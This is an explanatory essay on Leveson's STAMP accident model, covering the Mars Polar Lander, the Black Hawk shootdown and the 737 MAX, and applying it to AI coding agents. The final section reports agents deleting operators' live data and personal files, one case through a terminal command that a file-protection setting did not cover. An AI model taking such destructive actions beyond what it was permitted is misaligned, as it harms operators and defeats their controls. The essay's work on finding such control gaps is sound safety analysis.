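# Process-Model Mismatch Between AI Developers, Integrators and Operators: What Leveson's STAMP Explains About Deployment Accidents

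## Accidents as failures of control: the STAMP model

The Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) is a theory of why accidents happen. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published it in 2004, and engineers in aviation, defence and car-making now use methods derived from it. The theory treats safety as a matter of control. An accident happens when the controls on a system do not keep it within safe limits, often because a person or machine in charge is acting on a wrong picture of the system. Leveson calls the controller's picture, right or wrong, a process model.

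STAMP grew out of work on aircraft, spacecraft and chemical plants. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because AI products reach users through three parties. A developer trains the AI model (the neural network, not a process model). An integrator builds the AI model into a product, adding instructions, tools and permissions, and an operator runs that product day to day. Each party acts on its own expectations of what the AI model will do, and may not see what the other two see.

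### Chains of failures

Most safety engineering rests on an older idea, that an accident is the last event in a chain. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of a tank: moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the operating pressure bursts it, and flying fragments injure people nearby. If accidents work like this, engineers should make each part less likely to fail, or put a barrier between one failure and the next. This is why they use backup parts and safety margins, and give people checklists.

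STAMP allows for parts breaking. Leveson objects that a chain of events leaves too much out, and that the investigator largely chooses where it starts and what links it. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) uses the example of an American Airlines jet that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed R into the flight computer. R meant Rozo on the paper chart, but in the computer it meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes that the pilot made the request and then typed R. But Leveson lists seven explanations of the link between those two events, from the pilot's haste to the absence of a worldwide standard for navigation databases, and each one fully accounts for the sequence. An investigator looking for someone to blame will probably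 stop at the pilot.

There is a further class of accident that the chain handles badly, where no link is a broken part.

### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. It was designed to fire its engines during descent and cut them when sensors on its legs detected touchdown. Those sensors also produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded high above the ground, and the software accepted any touchdown signal that lasted for two consecutive readings, according to the investigators' findings in SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. The software therefore registered a landing and shut the engines down while the craft was still about 40 metres up. It would have hit the surface at about 50 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions*.

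*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) calls this a component interaction accident. The legs behaved normally, including the noise in their signal, and the software responded to that signal as its engineers had been told it should. Making either component more reliable would not have helped, since a leg that produced the false signal more consistently would only have made a crash more likely.

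The textbook version slightly simplifies the case. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from the laboratory that managed the mission, gives the early shutdown only as the probable cause, because the craft sent no data during its descent and the review board could not rule out every other cause. Whether the software "failed" also depends on which requirement is used to judge it. Engineers knew about the false signal, and the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's reports that the flight software was required to ignore such events, though the requirement did not specifically describe them. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) adds that neither the software specification nor the test plans called for a check against transient signals. The claim that "no part had failed" is true if failure means breaking the specification that the programmers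 worked from, but arguable if failure is defined more loosely.

According to the JPL report, a team of more than 50 senior engineers drew up a fault tree, a standard tool of the chain-of-failures school, before the landing. It included the false touchdown signal, so the older method did find the hazard. The team did not pursue it because the contractor's description of the software's design and testing left them with no concerns. Their process model of the software was wrong, and the information they received was consistent with it.

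### Constraints, and what counts as control

The basic unit of STAMP is the safety constraint, a condition that must hold to avoid a loss. For the lander, the constraint was that it must not strike the surface with more than a certain force. Leveson's 2004 paper also describes a chemical reactor in England where cooling water had to be flowing whenever catalyst went in. The programmers of the computer that ran the valves had been told that if anything went wrong, it should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. One day a gearbox ran low on oil just after the catalyst had gone in, when the computer had only begun to increase the water. Following its instructions, the computer kept the water at a low rate, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every component worked as specified, but the specification did not enforce the safety constraint.

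Leveson uses "control" more broadly than in ordinary speech, to mean any enforcement of a constraint, including through physical design, maintenance procedures, management, regulation, culture and even self-interest. Some controls have no controller. For example, if an engineer runs the circuit for a high-power outlet through the door that covers it, opening the door cuts the power. Replacing that circuit with a sensor and a computer that sends a shut-off command makes the design more flexible, but the computer must correctly track whether the door is open, which the simple circuit never had to do.

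STAMP defines control so broadly that any accident can be described as a failure to enforce a constraint, which makes the theory hard to refute. The description is useful because it leads investigators to examine the control structure and the process models inside it.

A control structure is a map of the controllers, the actions they can take and the feedback they receive. Leveson's generic version for a regulated industry has the legislature at the top, followed by regulators and courts, company management, and finally the people and automatic controllers who run the physical process. Laws, standards, budgets and commands travel down the hierarchy, while incident reports, audits and sensor readings travel up. The map has two of these hierarchies, one for developing the system and one for operating it, and they need links between them. For example, an aircraft manufacturer has to tell airlines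 what it assumed in its safety analysis about how they would fly the aircraft, and the airlines have to report back on how it performs. Leveson and Thomas warn that showing a command or feedback path on the map does not mean that the command will be obeyed, or that the feedback will arrive or be accurate.

### Round one control loop

Leveson, drawing on the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, says that a controller such as a thermostat needs a goal, a way of acting on the process, a way of observing it and a model of it.

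When a thermostat in a room at 17 degrees is set to 20, that setting is its goal. Its process model contains the current temperature, the setting, and perhaps a rule about how heating changes the temperature. Because the process model has the room below the setting, the thermostat switches the heater on, which is its control action. The sensor then reads 18, and later 19. Each reading is feedback that replaces the old temperature in the process model. At 20, the thermostat switches the heater off.

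If a hot lamp stands beside the sensor, the sensor correctly reads 24 degrees for the air around it while the rest of the room drops towards freezing. The thermostat leaves the heater off, and the pipes may burst even though the sensor, switch and heater all work.

In STAMP's terms the thermostat has committed an unsafe control action, here by omission. There are four kinds, and Leveson and Thomas illustrate them with the automatic brake controller of an airliner:

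| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The controller does not brake after landing, although the crew has armed it |
| Given when it creates a hazard | It brakes during a normal take-off |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | It starts braking too long after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

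Whether braking is safe depends on the context, so the description of an unsafe control action must always include the context. An unsafe control action does not always lead to an accident. If the brakes come on during take-off, the pilots may notice and disconnect the controller in time, but the analysis assumes that they may not. Leveson also allows for accidents in which the controller gives the right command but the process does not carry it out, for example because a valve sticks or a subordinate ignores the command.

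### Process models and measuring channels

Leveson argues that every controller must have a model of the process it controls, an idea she takes from a 1970 paper by Conant and Ashby. This process model may be a couple of variables in a valve controller or, in a person, what psychologists call a mental model. Either way, it must contain the current state of the process, the ways that state can change, and the relationships that ought to hold among the parts of the process. The manager of an oil refinery needs to know how well staff have maintained the safety equipment and whether they follow the safety rules. The oil company's chief executive has a much less detailed picture of any one refinery, but needs a broader picture of safety across the company.

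Using the term "process model" for all of these lets an investigator ask the same questions at every level, but it makes the term somewhat less precise. An engineer can read a valve controller's process model directly from its memory, while investigators have to reconstruct a chief executive's from documents, interviews and decisions. After an accident, they may be tempted to infer a mistaken belief from a wrong decision and then use that belief to explain the decision. The explanation is useful only if there is separate evidence of what the person believed.

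Some process models are wrong from the start because of bad training or a bad assumption. Others become inaccurate because feedback is missing, false or late, or because the controller misreads it. Where several controllers share a process, their process models must also agree with one another. Leveson emphasizes feedback, citing the systems theory principle that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel", the path by which information about the process returns to the controller. In several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve's indicator showed only that power had reached the valve, not whether the valve had moved, and the people in the control room had no reason to suspect this.

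*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) restates the theory and applies it to a 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. While restarting the plant after maintenance, the operators increased the heat when it was already too high and did not respond to alarms. Most accident reports would call this human error. But the reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots forming inside it, and the displays would not have shown even a more attentive crew how fast the temperature was rising. The staff also expected alarms and pressure swings during a start-up. Everyone, including the plant's designers, believed that ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm the reactor, could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed since then and nobody had repeated them.

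The protective equipment at Moerdijk also worked as designed. One device closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which trapped the gas that was raising the pressure.

### STPA and CAST

STAMP is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, and gives no procedure for finding or explaining one. Two methods do that.

Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, to look for hazards before an accident happens. They first agree on the losses they want to prevent and name the hazards, meaning system states that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One example is "Aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground", which they invert to get a safety constraint. Next they draw the control structure and ask how each control action could be unsafe in each of the four ways. Finally, they work out why a controller might act unsafely, whether from a wrong process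 model, missing feedback, a flawed requirement or a broken part, and why a sound command might not be carried out properly. The analysis needs only a rough drawing of who controls what, so engineers can begin before a detailed design exists, while changes are still easy to make.

Causal Analysis based on STAMP, or CAST, works backwards from an accident to explain why the control structure did not enforce the safety constraint, looking beyond the people closest to the accident. For each controller, from the control room up to the regulator, the analyst asks what it was responsible for, what feedback it had, and what process model made its actions look reasonable at the time. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists STAMP and CAST as one of four systems-based approaches to accident analysis in wide use since about 2000. CAST depends heavily on what the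 original investigators thought to ask. Working from the official report on Moerdijk, Leveson could only surmise some of the reasons for management's decisions, and the report gives no reason for leaving the automatic control system without an emergency stop.

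## How controllers of one system come to hold different pictures of it

Designers form a process model of a system before it exists, and operators form theirs from what the designers tell them and from running the system. The system keeps changing. By the time of an accident, people may be using several different process models of it, possibly none of them accurate.

### The designer, the operator and the actual system

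Leveson shows this in a diagram with three corners. The first is the designer's process model, which describes ideals and averages. For example, a designer may assume an average closing time for a valve, while the real valves each close a little faster or slower. The second is the actual system, which differs from the design because of variations in manufacturing and construction, and keeps changing as it ages and is modified. The third is the operator's process model, which comes partly from training and written procedures and partly from experience.

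Operators' training and procedures come from the designer's process model, so operators inherit its errors and have to correct them on the job. Their employer updates the manuals, but always after a delay. Leveson argues that operators can discover a change in the system only by experimenting. They act, compare the result with what they expected, and sometimes cross the limits of safe behaviour while learning where those limits now are. Her claim is slightly overstated, because an engineer can warn operators of a planned change. But the warning will describe the change as the engineer intended it, and operators get no warning of unplanned changes, such as a valve slowing down with age.

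Operators are hard to judge by whether they followed the rules. At Three Mile Island, one of the operators' major mistakes was following the utility's procedures. When operators depart from a procedure because they understand the plant better than its designer did, people consider them to be doing their job, but people usually blame them if they understand it less well, even when their process model was reasonable given the information they had. Heavy automation makes the problem worse by giving operators fewer chances to test what they believe about the plant.

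### What counts as a mismatch

Suppose that the true state of a system is $s$, and that controller $i$ believes the state to be $m_i$. The controller has to choose an action on the basis of $m_i$, but the action takes effect in $s$. It is unsafe if it breaks a safety constraint in $s$, however harmless it would have been in $m_i$. There is a mismatch if $m_i$ differs from $s$, or if two controllers' process models, $m_1$ and $m_2$, differ from each other. (A controller can be wrong in the same way about how the system changes or responds.)

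Controllers can agree and still be wrong. If two operators both believe a tank is half full when it is nearly full, either of them may open the inlet and flood the floor, and comparing estimates beforehand would only have made them more confident. Disagreement can also be harmless. If one operator thinks the tank is 40% full, the other thinks 50%, and the true figure is 45%, both are wrong, but either can safely run the inlet for another minute.

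A mismatch therefore matters when it is large enough, and in the right place, to turn a safe action into an unsafe one. Leveson accepts that no process model is ever complete, and asks only that it be complete enough for controllers to use without breaking a safety constraint. Accident investigators who look for mismatches will find some in almost any organisation. To call one a cause, they need to show that the controller would probably have acted differently with an accurate process model. Some controllers understand the situation well enough and act unsafely anyway, because they have a bad procedure or put another goal ahead of safety.

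### Where the errors come from

Some process models are wrong from the start. Leveson cites a study by Robyn Lutz of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that affected safety came mostly from differences between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system, rather than from programmers implementing the requirements incorrectly. The study covered only two spacecraft, and engineers caught the errors before they did damage, but the finding fits accidents such as the loss of an F-18 fighter that got into an attitude its engineers had assumed was impossible and had not programmed the software to handle.

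On the flight that crashed near Cali, some of the feedback was missing. The cockpit displays left out the navigation points behind the aircraft, which helped keep the crew from realising that they had already passed the one they were looking for. In other cases the feedback arrives but the controller misinterprets it. When the navigation unit on the Ariane 5 rocket sent an error message, the software controlling the rocket's attitude treated it as flight data and gave the engine nozzles an unsafe command.

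Delay is harder to eliminate, because every measurement takes some time. The chlorine left in the water gives a water utility a quick indication of contamination. Laboratory analysis is more accurate but takes longer, and until the result comes back, the utility's process model describes the water as it was at the time of sampling. Even a prompt measurement may need interpretation. An airliner's collision-avoidance system, for example, calculates the distance to another aircraft from the time a radio message takes to go there and back.

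### Boundaries and overlaps

All of this can happen to a single controller, but multiple controllers must also work out who is responsible for what. The French psychologist Jacques Leplat, whose work Leveson draws on, suggested that accidents are most likely in boundary areas, where separately controlled processes meet, and in overlap areas, where two or more controllers act on the same process.

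At one iron and steel plant, accidents were frequent at the boundary between the blast furnace and transport departments. A signal meant to tell transport workers about the state of the furnace had stopped working, and each department was waiting for the other to repair it. The researcher Faverge thought that the risk in such cases depends on how many levels of management separate the workers from a common boss. Something similar happened before the loss of a Milstar military satellite, whose launch vehicle carried a computer tape with a typing error. Several groups were responsible for testing, but none of them ran the software with the actual tape because each assumed that another group had.

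Leplat also cites a study of the steel industry in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas of co-activity, or overlap, although these were only a small percentage of all areas of activity. This is the best number available for the idea, but it comes from one industry and counts damage to property. It also compares incidents with the number of areas, not with the amount of work done in them. If the shared areas were also the busiest or the most dangerous, some of these incidents would have happened however responsibility was divided.

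When two controllers' responsibilities overlap, their actions can each be reasonable and still be dangerous together. As an Airbus A320 approached Bangalore, the pilot switched off his flight director, an instrument that guides the crew, and assumed the copilot would do the same, but the copilot did not. With one flight director still on, the aircraft entered a mode that did not control its airspeed as the pilot expected, which contributed to its crash short of the runway. Before two aircraft collided over southern Germany in 2002, the collision-avoidance system and the air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. One crew followed the system and the other followed the controller. The aircraft would have stayed apart if both crews had followed the same source.

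### Asynchronous evolution

In another common pattern, which Leplat called asynchronous evolution, one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. The change may be carefully designed, or the part can wear out. Engineers gave the Ariane 5 a different trajectory from the Ariane 4 but kept the older rocket's navigation software, which contained an assumption that was no longer true. In 1998, controllers lost contact with the SOHO solar observatory partly because nobody had told them about a change to one of their procedures.

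Sometimes a system's use changes while the system stays the same. The engineers who analysed the hazards of early pacemakers assumed that the patients would be adults, lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began to implant pacemakers in children. Leveson recommends that designers record the assumptions behind a safety analysis, so that somebody can check them when circumstances change. This works only if the designers noticed they were making an assumption and the person who changes the use knows the record exists.

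### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, in clear weather over northern Iraq, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The evidence about who believed what is unusually good, partly because relatives of the dead pressed for answers. Leveson's analysis uses the official accident report, two books and GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), in which the US Congress's audit office reviewed the military's investigations.

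The United States and its allies had barred Iraqi aircraft from the area north of the 36th parallel to protect the Kurds. Each day, F-15s were supposed to enter this no-fly zone first and search it for hostile aircraft. An AWACS, a radar plane, tracked and directed the traffic from over Turkey. The Army's helicopters mostly flew to a headquarters at Zakhu, just inside Iraq, but sometimes went further.

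That morning the Black Hawks reported to the AWACS as they entered the zone, landed at Zakhu, and half an hour later reported that they were leaving. They were taking allied officers and Kurdish representatives to Irbil, deep inside the zone. As they flew through the mountains, their signals faded from the AWACS's screens. The F-15s entered the zone and within two minutes detected something flying low and slow. The lead pilot queried it electronically and did not get the reply that a friendly aircraft should give. He reported the contact to the AWACS twice. The controller first answered "clean there", meaning that he had nothing on his radar, and then "hits there", meaning that he had a radar contact. The answer for a friendly aircraft would have been "paint there". Each pilot flew past the helicopters once. The lead pilot identified them as Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq used, and about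 seven minutes after the first radar contact each F-15 fired a missile.

All the equipment had worked as intended, except perhaps the electronic identification system. The table lists what each party believed or had heard from others.

| Party | Radios and codes | Aircraft | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-15 pilots | Had a list of aircraft types to call on ordinary radio, which did not include the Black Hawk | Thought that they were the first friendly aircraft in the zone, and that the helicopters were Iraqi | May have thought that they could fire on their own authority |
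| Black Hawk crews | Thought that they should use the same frequency and code inside the zone as outside | Did not know where the F-15s were | Thought that the AWACS was tracking them |
| AWACS controllers | Knew that the helicopters used the outside frequency and code, and were used to it | Mostly did not know that the helicopters were there; one thought that they were near the border | Disagreed about who, if anyone, had to track helicopters |
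| Command officer on the AWACS | Thought that "engaged" meant going down for a closer look | Thought that the Black Hawks had landed | Thought that the pilots would ask him before firing |
| Task force commander | Had heard that the helicopters' use of the outside frequency was a safety measure | Thought that all the fighter squadrons had the helicopters' flight times | Thought that the AWACS was tracking the helicopters |

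The F-15s had new radios that jumped between frequencies to avoid jamming, but many Army helicopters did not. One of the two Black Hawks had one, but the Air Force would not provide the codes to synchronise it because not all of the Army's other helicopters could use them. F-15 pilots could talk to older radios by switching to an ordinary mode, and they had orders to do so for certain types of aircraft, but the list of those types left out the Black Hawk. Somebody had also decided to keep the helicopters on the frequency for flights outside the zone. The people who wrote the F-15s' procedures never heard about this decision, and neither, apparently, did the official investigators. Leveson found it only in a book by Joan Piper, a victim's mother who had attended the hearings.

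The Army and the Air Force also had different instructions about identification codes. About two years earlier, Air Force staff had decided that aircraft should change their code on entering the zone, and put this in the daily orders. But there were two versions of the orders, and the Army's version left out the instruction. The president of the accident board concluded that the F-15s got no reply because the helicopters were using the wrong code. GAO considered this conclusion an error, because a later Air Force analysis indicated that the pilots should have had a reply to some of their queries whatever code the helicopters were using. The mismatch over codes may therefore have made no difference to the outcome. Nobody has fully explained why the pilots got no reply.

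The F-15 pilots had good reason to think they were alone in the zone. Standing orders required a fighter sweep before any other aircraft entered. The schedule they carried, which they had reviewed at their briefing, listed them first and showed no helicopters. Minutes before entering the zone, the lead pilot checked with the command officer on the AWACS, who had nothing to add. Several of these sources drew on the same daily orders, so comparing them could not expose an error in those orders. The daily orders did mention the Black Hawks, but gave their times only "as required". The Army also had an exemption that let its helicopters in before the fighters, and nobody had told the F-15 pilots. An F-16 squadron across the street knew the helicopters' plans because F-16s often flew low, and its staff had gone to collect the information themselves.

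Flying past the helicopters should have given the pilots independent evidence. The lead pilot passed them at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to one side, and testified that he got three glances of less than 1.25 seconds each. Only 5% of the slides in the pilots' last recognition training had shown helicopters. The photographs the Army supplied of its own helicopters were taken from the ground, and none showed a Black Hawk with the external fuel tanks that made it look like a Hind. When test pilots repeated the pass for the accident board, they could not identify the helicopters or see any of the six American flags on each one. The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm what he had seen. The wingman said "tally two", and later testified that he meant only that he saw two helicopters.

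GAO writes that the AWACS crew knew about the Black Hawks. Leveson's more detailed account shows that one controller had this knowledge, the one who handled flights to and from the zone. Under the written procedures, he should have passed the helicopters to a colleague once they crossed the border. Crews had stopped doing this because the helicopters normally spent only a few minutes inside the zone, and handing them over twice seemed a waste of time. The shortcut was probably safe as long as the helicopters stayed near Zakhu. That day the Black Hawk crew gave the code name of their destination, "Lima". The controller did not know which town this meant and did not look it up.

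It was also unclear who was responsible for unidentified aircraft. The surveillance officer thought her responsibility ended at the 36th parallel, while the other controllers thought she was identifying unknown aircraft throughout the zone. She put an arrow on the senior director's screen to mark the helicopters' last known position, but the director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared automatically after 60 seconds.

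The task force commander had tried harder than most to learn how things worked. He often flew on the Black Hawks as a passenger, where he heard their crews report their positions and had no sign that the AWACS crew was ignoring the reports. He also flew with the F-16 squadron that had collected the helicopters' flight times itself, so he heard those times at its briefings and wrongly assumed that every squadron had them.

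The command arrangements above all these people had also failed to keep up with changes in the operation. In September 1991 it shifted from ground troops towards air patrols, but the task force never properly updated its plan, and the post that coordinated the Army and the Air Force disappeared in the change. Helicopter pilots complained in October 1993, according to Piper, that fighters kept locking their radar onto them, and asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots, but they did not get new radios until after the shootdown.

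Wrong process models explain fairly well why the F-15 pilots took the helicopters for Iraqi ones, but less well why they fired so soon. Their orders required them to report any unknown aircraft to the command officer on the AWACS, who had the authority to stop them. GAO notes evidence that the pilots knew this, and says a senior officer had repeated the instruction about a week earlier, after other F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off an interception. Officials told GAO that the helicopters posed no threat and there was no need to hurry. One thought rivalry with the F-16 pilots, who were due in the zone shortly afterwards, may have played a part. Leveson reports all of this but thinks the pilots' motives are unknowable, since their accounts changed while they were under threat of prosecution. The reporting rule existed partly because pilots were likely to misidentify aircraft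 sooner or later, and these pilots could have followed it even with a wrong picture of what was in front of them.

The military investigated 14 officers and court-martialled one, the AWACS senior director, who was acquitted. Commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily orders within 24 hours.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The fighters and helicopters shared a commander, but an aircraft manufacturer and an airline are separate companies, like an AI developer and its customers. Pilots learn much of what they know about an aircraft from the manufacturer's manuals and training.

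Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing everyone on board. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019 with 157. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing had assessed the safety of the software involved.

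The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions these tended to push the nose up when it was already high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to lower the nose. It operated only when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from either of two sensors could activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS would push the nose down again.

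Boeing had to estimate how dangerous it would be if MCAS did this at the wrong moment, which depended on how pilots would respond. It assumed that they would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with normal movements of the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately adjust the trim to relieve the force on the control column, and would follow the procedures they had memorised. For a runaway stabiliser, this meant using two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor and then trimming by hand. On this basis Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Boeing used these assumptions for all its aircraft, and they were consistent with guidance from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing and the FAA had matching process models of the pilots, so neither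 was well placed to notice the other's mistake.

Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond to the fault, but it produced the fault by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating the false sensor reading that could cause MCAS to do so. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the column and saw the nose drop. On the real flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and produced alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Boeing's test therefore did not show whether pilots could recognise the fault among these other warnings.

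The pilots also had less information than they could have had. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing pointed regulators to MCAS's successful use on a military tanker, the KC-46, although the version on the MAX differed in key ways, and that pilots did not learn of the differences. The aviation magazine Flying links the lack of MCAS training to Boeing's belief that pilots would take a malfunction for a familiar runaway stabiliser. If that were right, pilots would not have needed to know about MCAS, because the runaway stabiliser procedure would have worked whatever was moving the stabiliser. Boeing's wrong process model of the pilots therefore helped to leave them with an incomplete process model of the aircraft.

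The Lion Air aircraft had shown the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. After several nose-down movements, that captain turned the system off with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and turned it off again. He trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing he told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light, none of which pointed directly to MCAS. On the next flight MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they did not fully correct.

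Nine days after that crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual. It described the repeated nose-down movements that a false sensor reading could cause, and included an instruction to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the crew of the Ethiopian Airlines flight discussed the cutout switches and used them, much as Boeing had expected. But the aircraft was already out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder recorded two brief movements of the electric trim, which suggests that the switches were no longer in cutout. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

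Unlike the Black Hawk shootdown, this accident began with a false sensor reading, which an older style of analysis would call a component failure. STAMP is more useful for explaining why one bad reading was so dangerous. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed they would. The board was working from preliminary information and was not analysing the pilots' own actions. Its main recommendation was that manufacturers who rely on pilots to respond correctly should take account of every alert that the same fault could set off. Better manuals alone would not have accounted for those alerts, and the Ethiopian crew's use of the cutout switches suggests that they knew at least part of what to do.

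## Who controls a deployed AI model: the case of coding agents

A coding agent is a product in which an AI model writes commands to complete a task. The product runs each command and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next one, until the task is finished. Many coding agents can use a terminal, a text window where programmers can run almost anything on a computer. If that computer can reach a company's live database, the agent probably can too.

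While the 737 MAX crashes involved a manufacturer and its airlines, a coding agent usually involves a developer, an integrator and an operator (the customer who gives the agent its work). A fourth company, the hosting provider, runs the servers that hold the operator's software and data. In July 2025 and again in April 2026, a coding agent deleted an operator's live data, and in both cases the people involved had different ideas of what the agent was able to do.

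### The control structure

The controlled process is the company's live data and the service that depends on it. The agent acts on this process, so it is a controller, but the four companies also try to control the agent. STAMP permits this. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which adapts STPA to AI, includes other controllers among the things a controller can control.

| Party | Control actions | Feedback | What it must know |
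|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the AI model, releases new versions, sets terms of use | Its own tests, and whatever customers report | How the AI model behaves on long tasks with powerful tools |
| Integrator | Writes standing instructions, chooses the agent's tools, decides which commands need approval | Session records, bug reports, complaints | Which commands its checks miss, and what the agent can reach on a customer's computer |
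| Hosting provider | Issues access tokens, carries out or delays commands, keeps backups | Incoming commands, requests for help | Whether the sender of a destructive command understands what it will destroy |
| Operator | Assigns tasks, writes project rules, stores tokens, approves or stops commands | The agent's messages, the provider's website, the state of its own product | What each token permits, where the live data and backups are, and whether anything enforces its rules |
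| Agent | Edits files, runs commands, reads and changes data | Command results, error messages, the contents of files | Which system it is working on, what a command will affect, and what it must not do |

Each party depends on the others for some of the information it needs. The hosting provider, for instance, can check that a delete command came with a valid token, but it can't tell from the command whether anyone at the customer's company wanted the deletion.

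For Leveson and Thomas, control means acting deliberately towards a goal, usually with authority over the thing controlled, so not everything that influences an agent is a control action. If a database returns an empty result and the agent responds with another command, the empty result is feedback. When an operator types "make no changes", the instruction is a control action even if the agent then changes something. An analyst has to draw the instruction on the map and ask what happens if it has no effect.

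An access token that does not permit deletion is a different kind of control. Like the outlet door that cuts the power when it opens, it works regardless of what the agent or the operator believes.

### Where control overlaps

Incidents in the steel industry were concentrated in areas where two groups worked on the same process. With a coding agent, the companies' control overlaps in the instructions they give it, its tools and permissions, and the filters that check its commands.

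The integrator gives the AI model standing instructions (a system prompt), the operator adds rules for the project, and the user adds a request. The model receives all three as text, and the developer has trained it to give some sources more weight than others. If two instructions conflict, or if none quite covers the case, the outcome depends on training that the operator has never seen.

A coding agent's tools overlap because a terminal can do most of what the other tools do. In *Critical incident*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reported that an agent had deleted a folder of personal documents. The reply explained that External-File Protection, Cursor's setting for protecting files outside the project, covers only the tools for editing and writing files, so a delete command in the terminal bypasses it. A user who turned the setting on could easily have assumed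 from its name that it covered the terminal too.

The agent can often use whatever permissions it finds. According to the same reply, an agent on Windows runs commands with the user's permissions anywhere on the disk, while on a Mac an additional layer restricts it. The operator may also have stored tokens (passwords for programs) in files that the agent can read. The hosting provider decided what those tokens could do, possibly years earlier and for a different purpose.

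Filters are checks that stop or delay a command. Cursor can ask for the user's approval unless the user has turned on Auto-Run or put the command on a list of permitted ones. A hosting provider can also ask for confirmation. Each company may leave out a check because it assumes another has one, as the groups responsible for testing the Milstar launch software did.

Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), argue that such gaps are hard to find because each party can generally see and control only the components it manages. They use "component cascade" for the build-up of effects as data passes from one component to the next. A "stakeholder cascade" is the same build-up described in terms of who set each component and could therefore explain or correct the result.

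Their example is a support chatbot for a company's employees. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a classifier bought from another firm labels the combination a mental health crisis, and the company receives a formal report about what may have been a moment of stress. As in the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, every component could have worked as specified. Whoever manages the classifier doesn't know what the database added, and the employee doesn't know about either the classifier or the added messages.

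Neumann and Singh think most testing misses this. Tests of the AI model alone leave out everything that integrators and operators add. Tests of the finished product include those additions but check the product only as a whole, so they may detect a problem without showing which combination of components caused it. Publishing the AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would help only partly, because the software around the model can remain closed. Agents also choose their tools as they work, so nobody can list the whole chain in advance.

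The paper argues from invented examples and does not measure how often cascades cause harm. It also overstates its case by calling unintended failures "inevitable" when components interact in ways no single party can observe. An access token without delete permission will prevent a deletion even if nobody understands the chain of events that led to the attempt.

### One hazard worked through

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to a system that warns doctors of blood infections in premature babies, a system that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the steps carried over but needed adapting, because AI models can be opaque, act with some autonomy and produce complicated outputs. They did not study a coding agent, which is in one respect easier to analyse than an image generator, because a command to delete a database is as definite as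 a command to apply an aircraft's brakes.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Loss | The company loses customer records that it needs to do business |
| Hazard | The live database does not contain the current customer records |
| Safety constraint | The live database must contain the current customer records |
| Constraint if the hazard occurs | Someone must notice that records are missing and restore them before customers need them |
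| Unsafe control action | The agent gives a delete command while its target is the live database |

The hazard is a condition of the whole system. "The token is too powerful" would be a poor way to state it, because that is one possible cause and would draw attention away from the others. The missing records become a loss if, for example, nobody has a usable copy.

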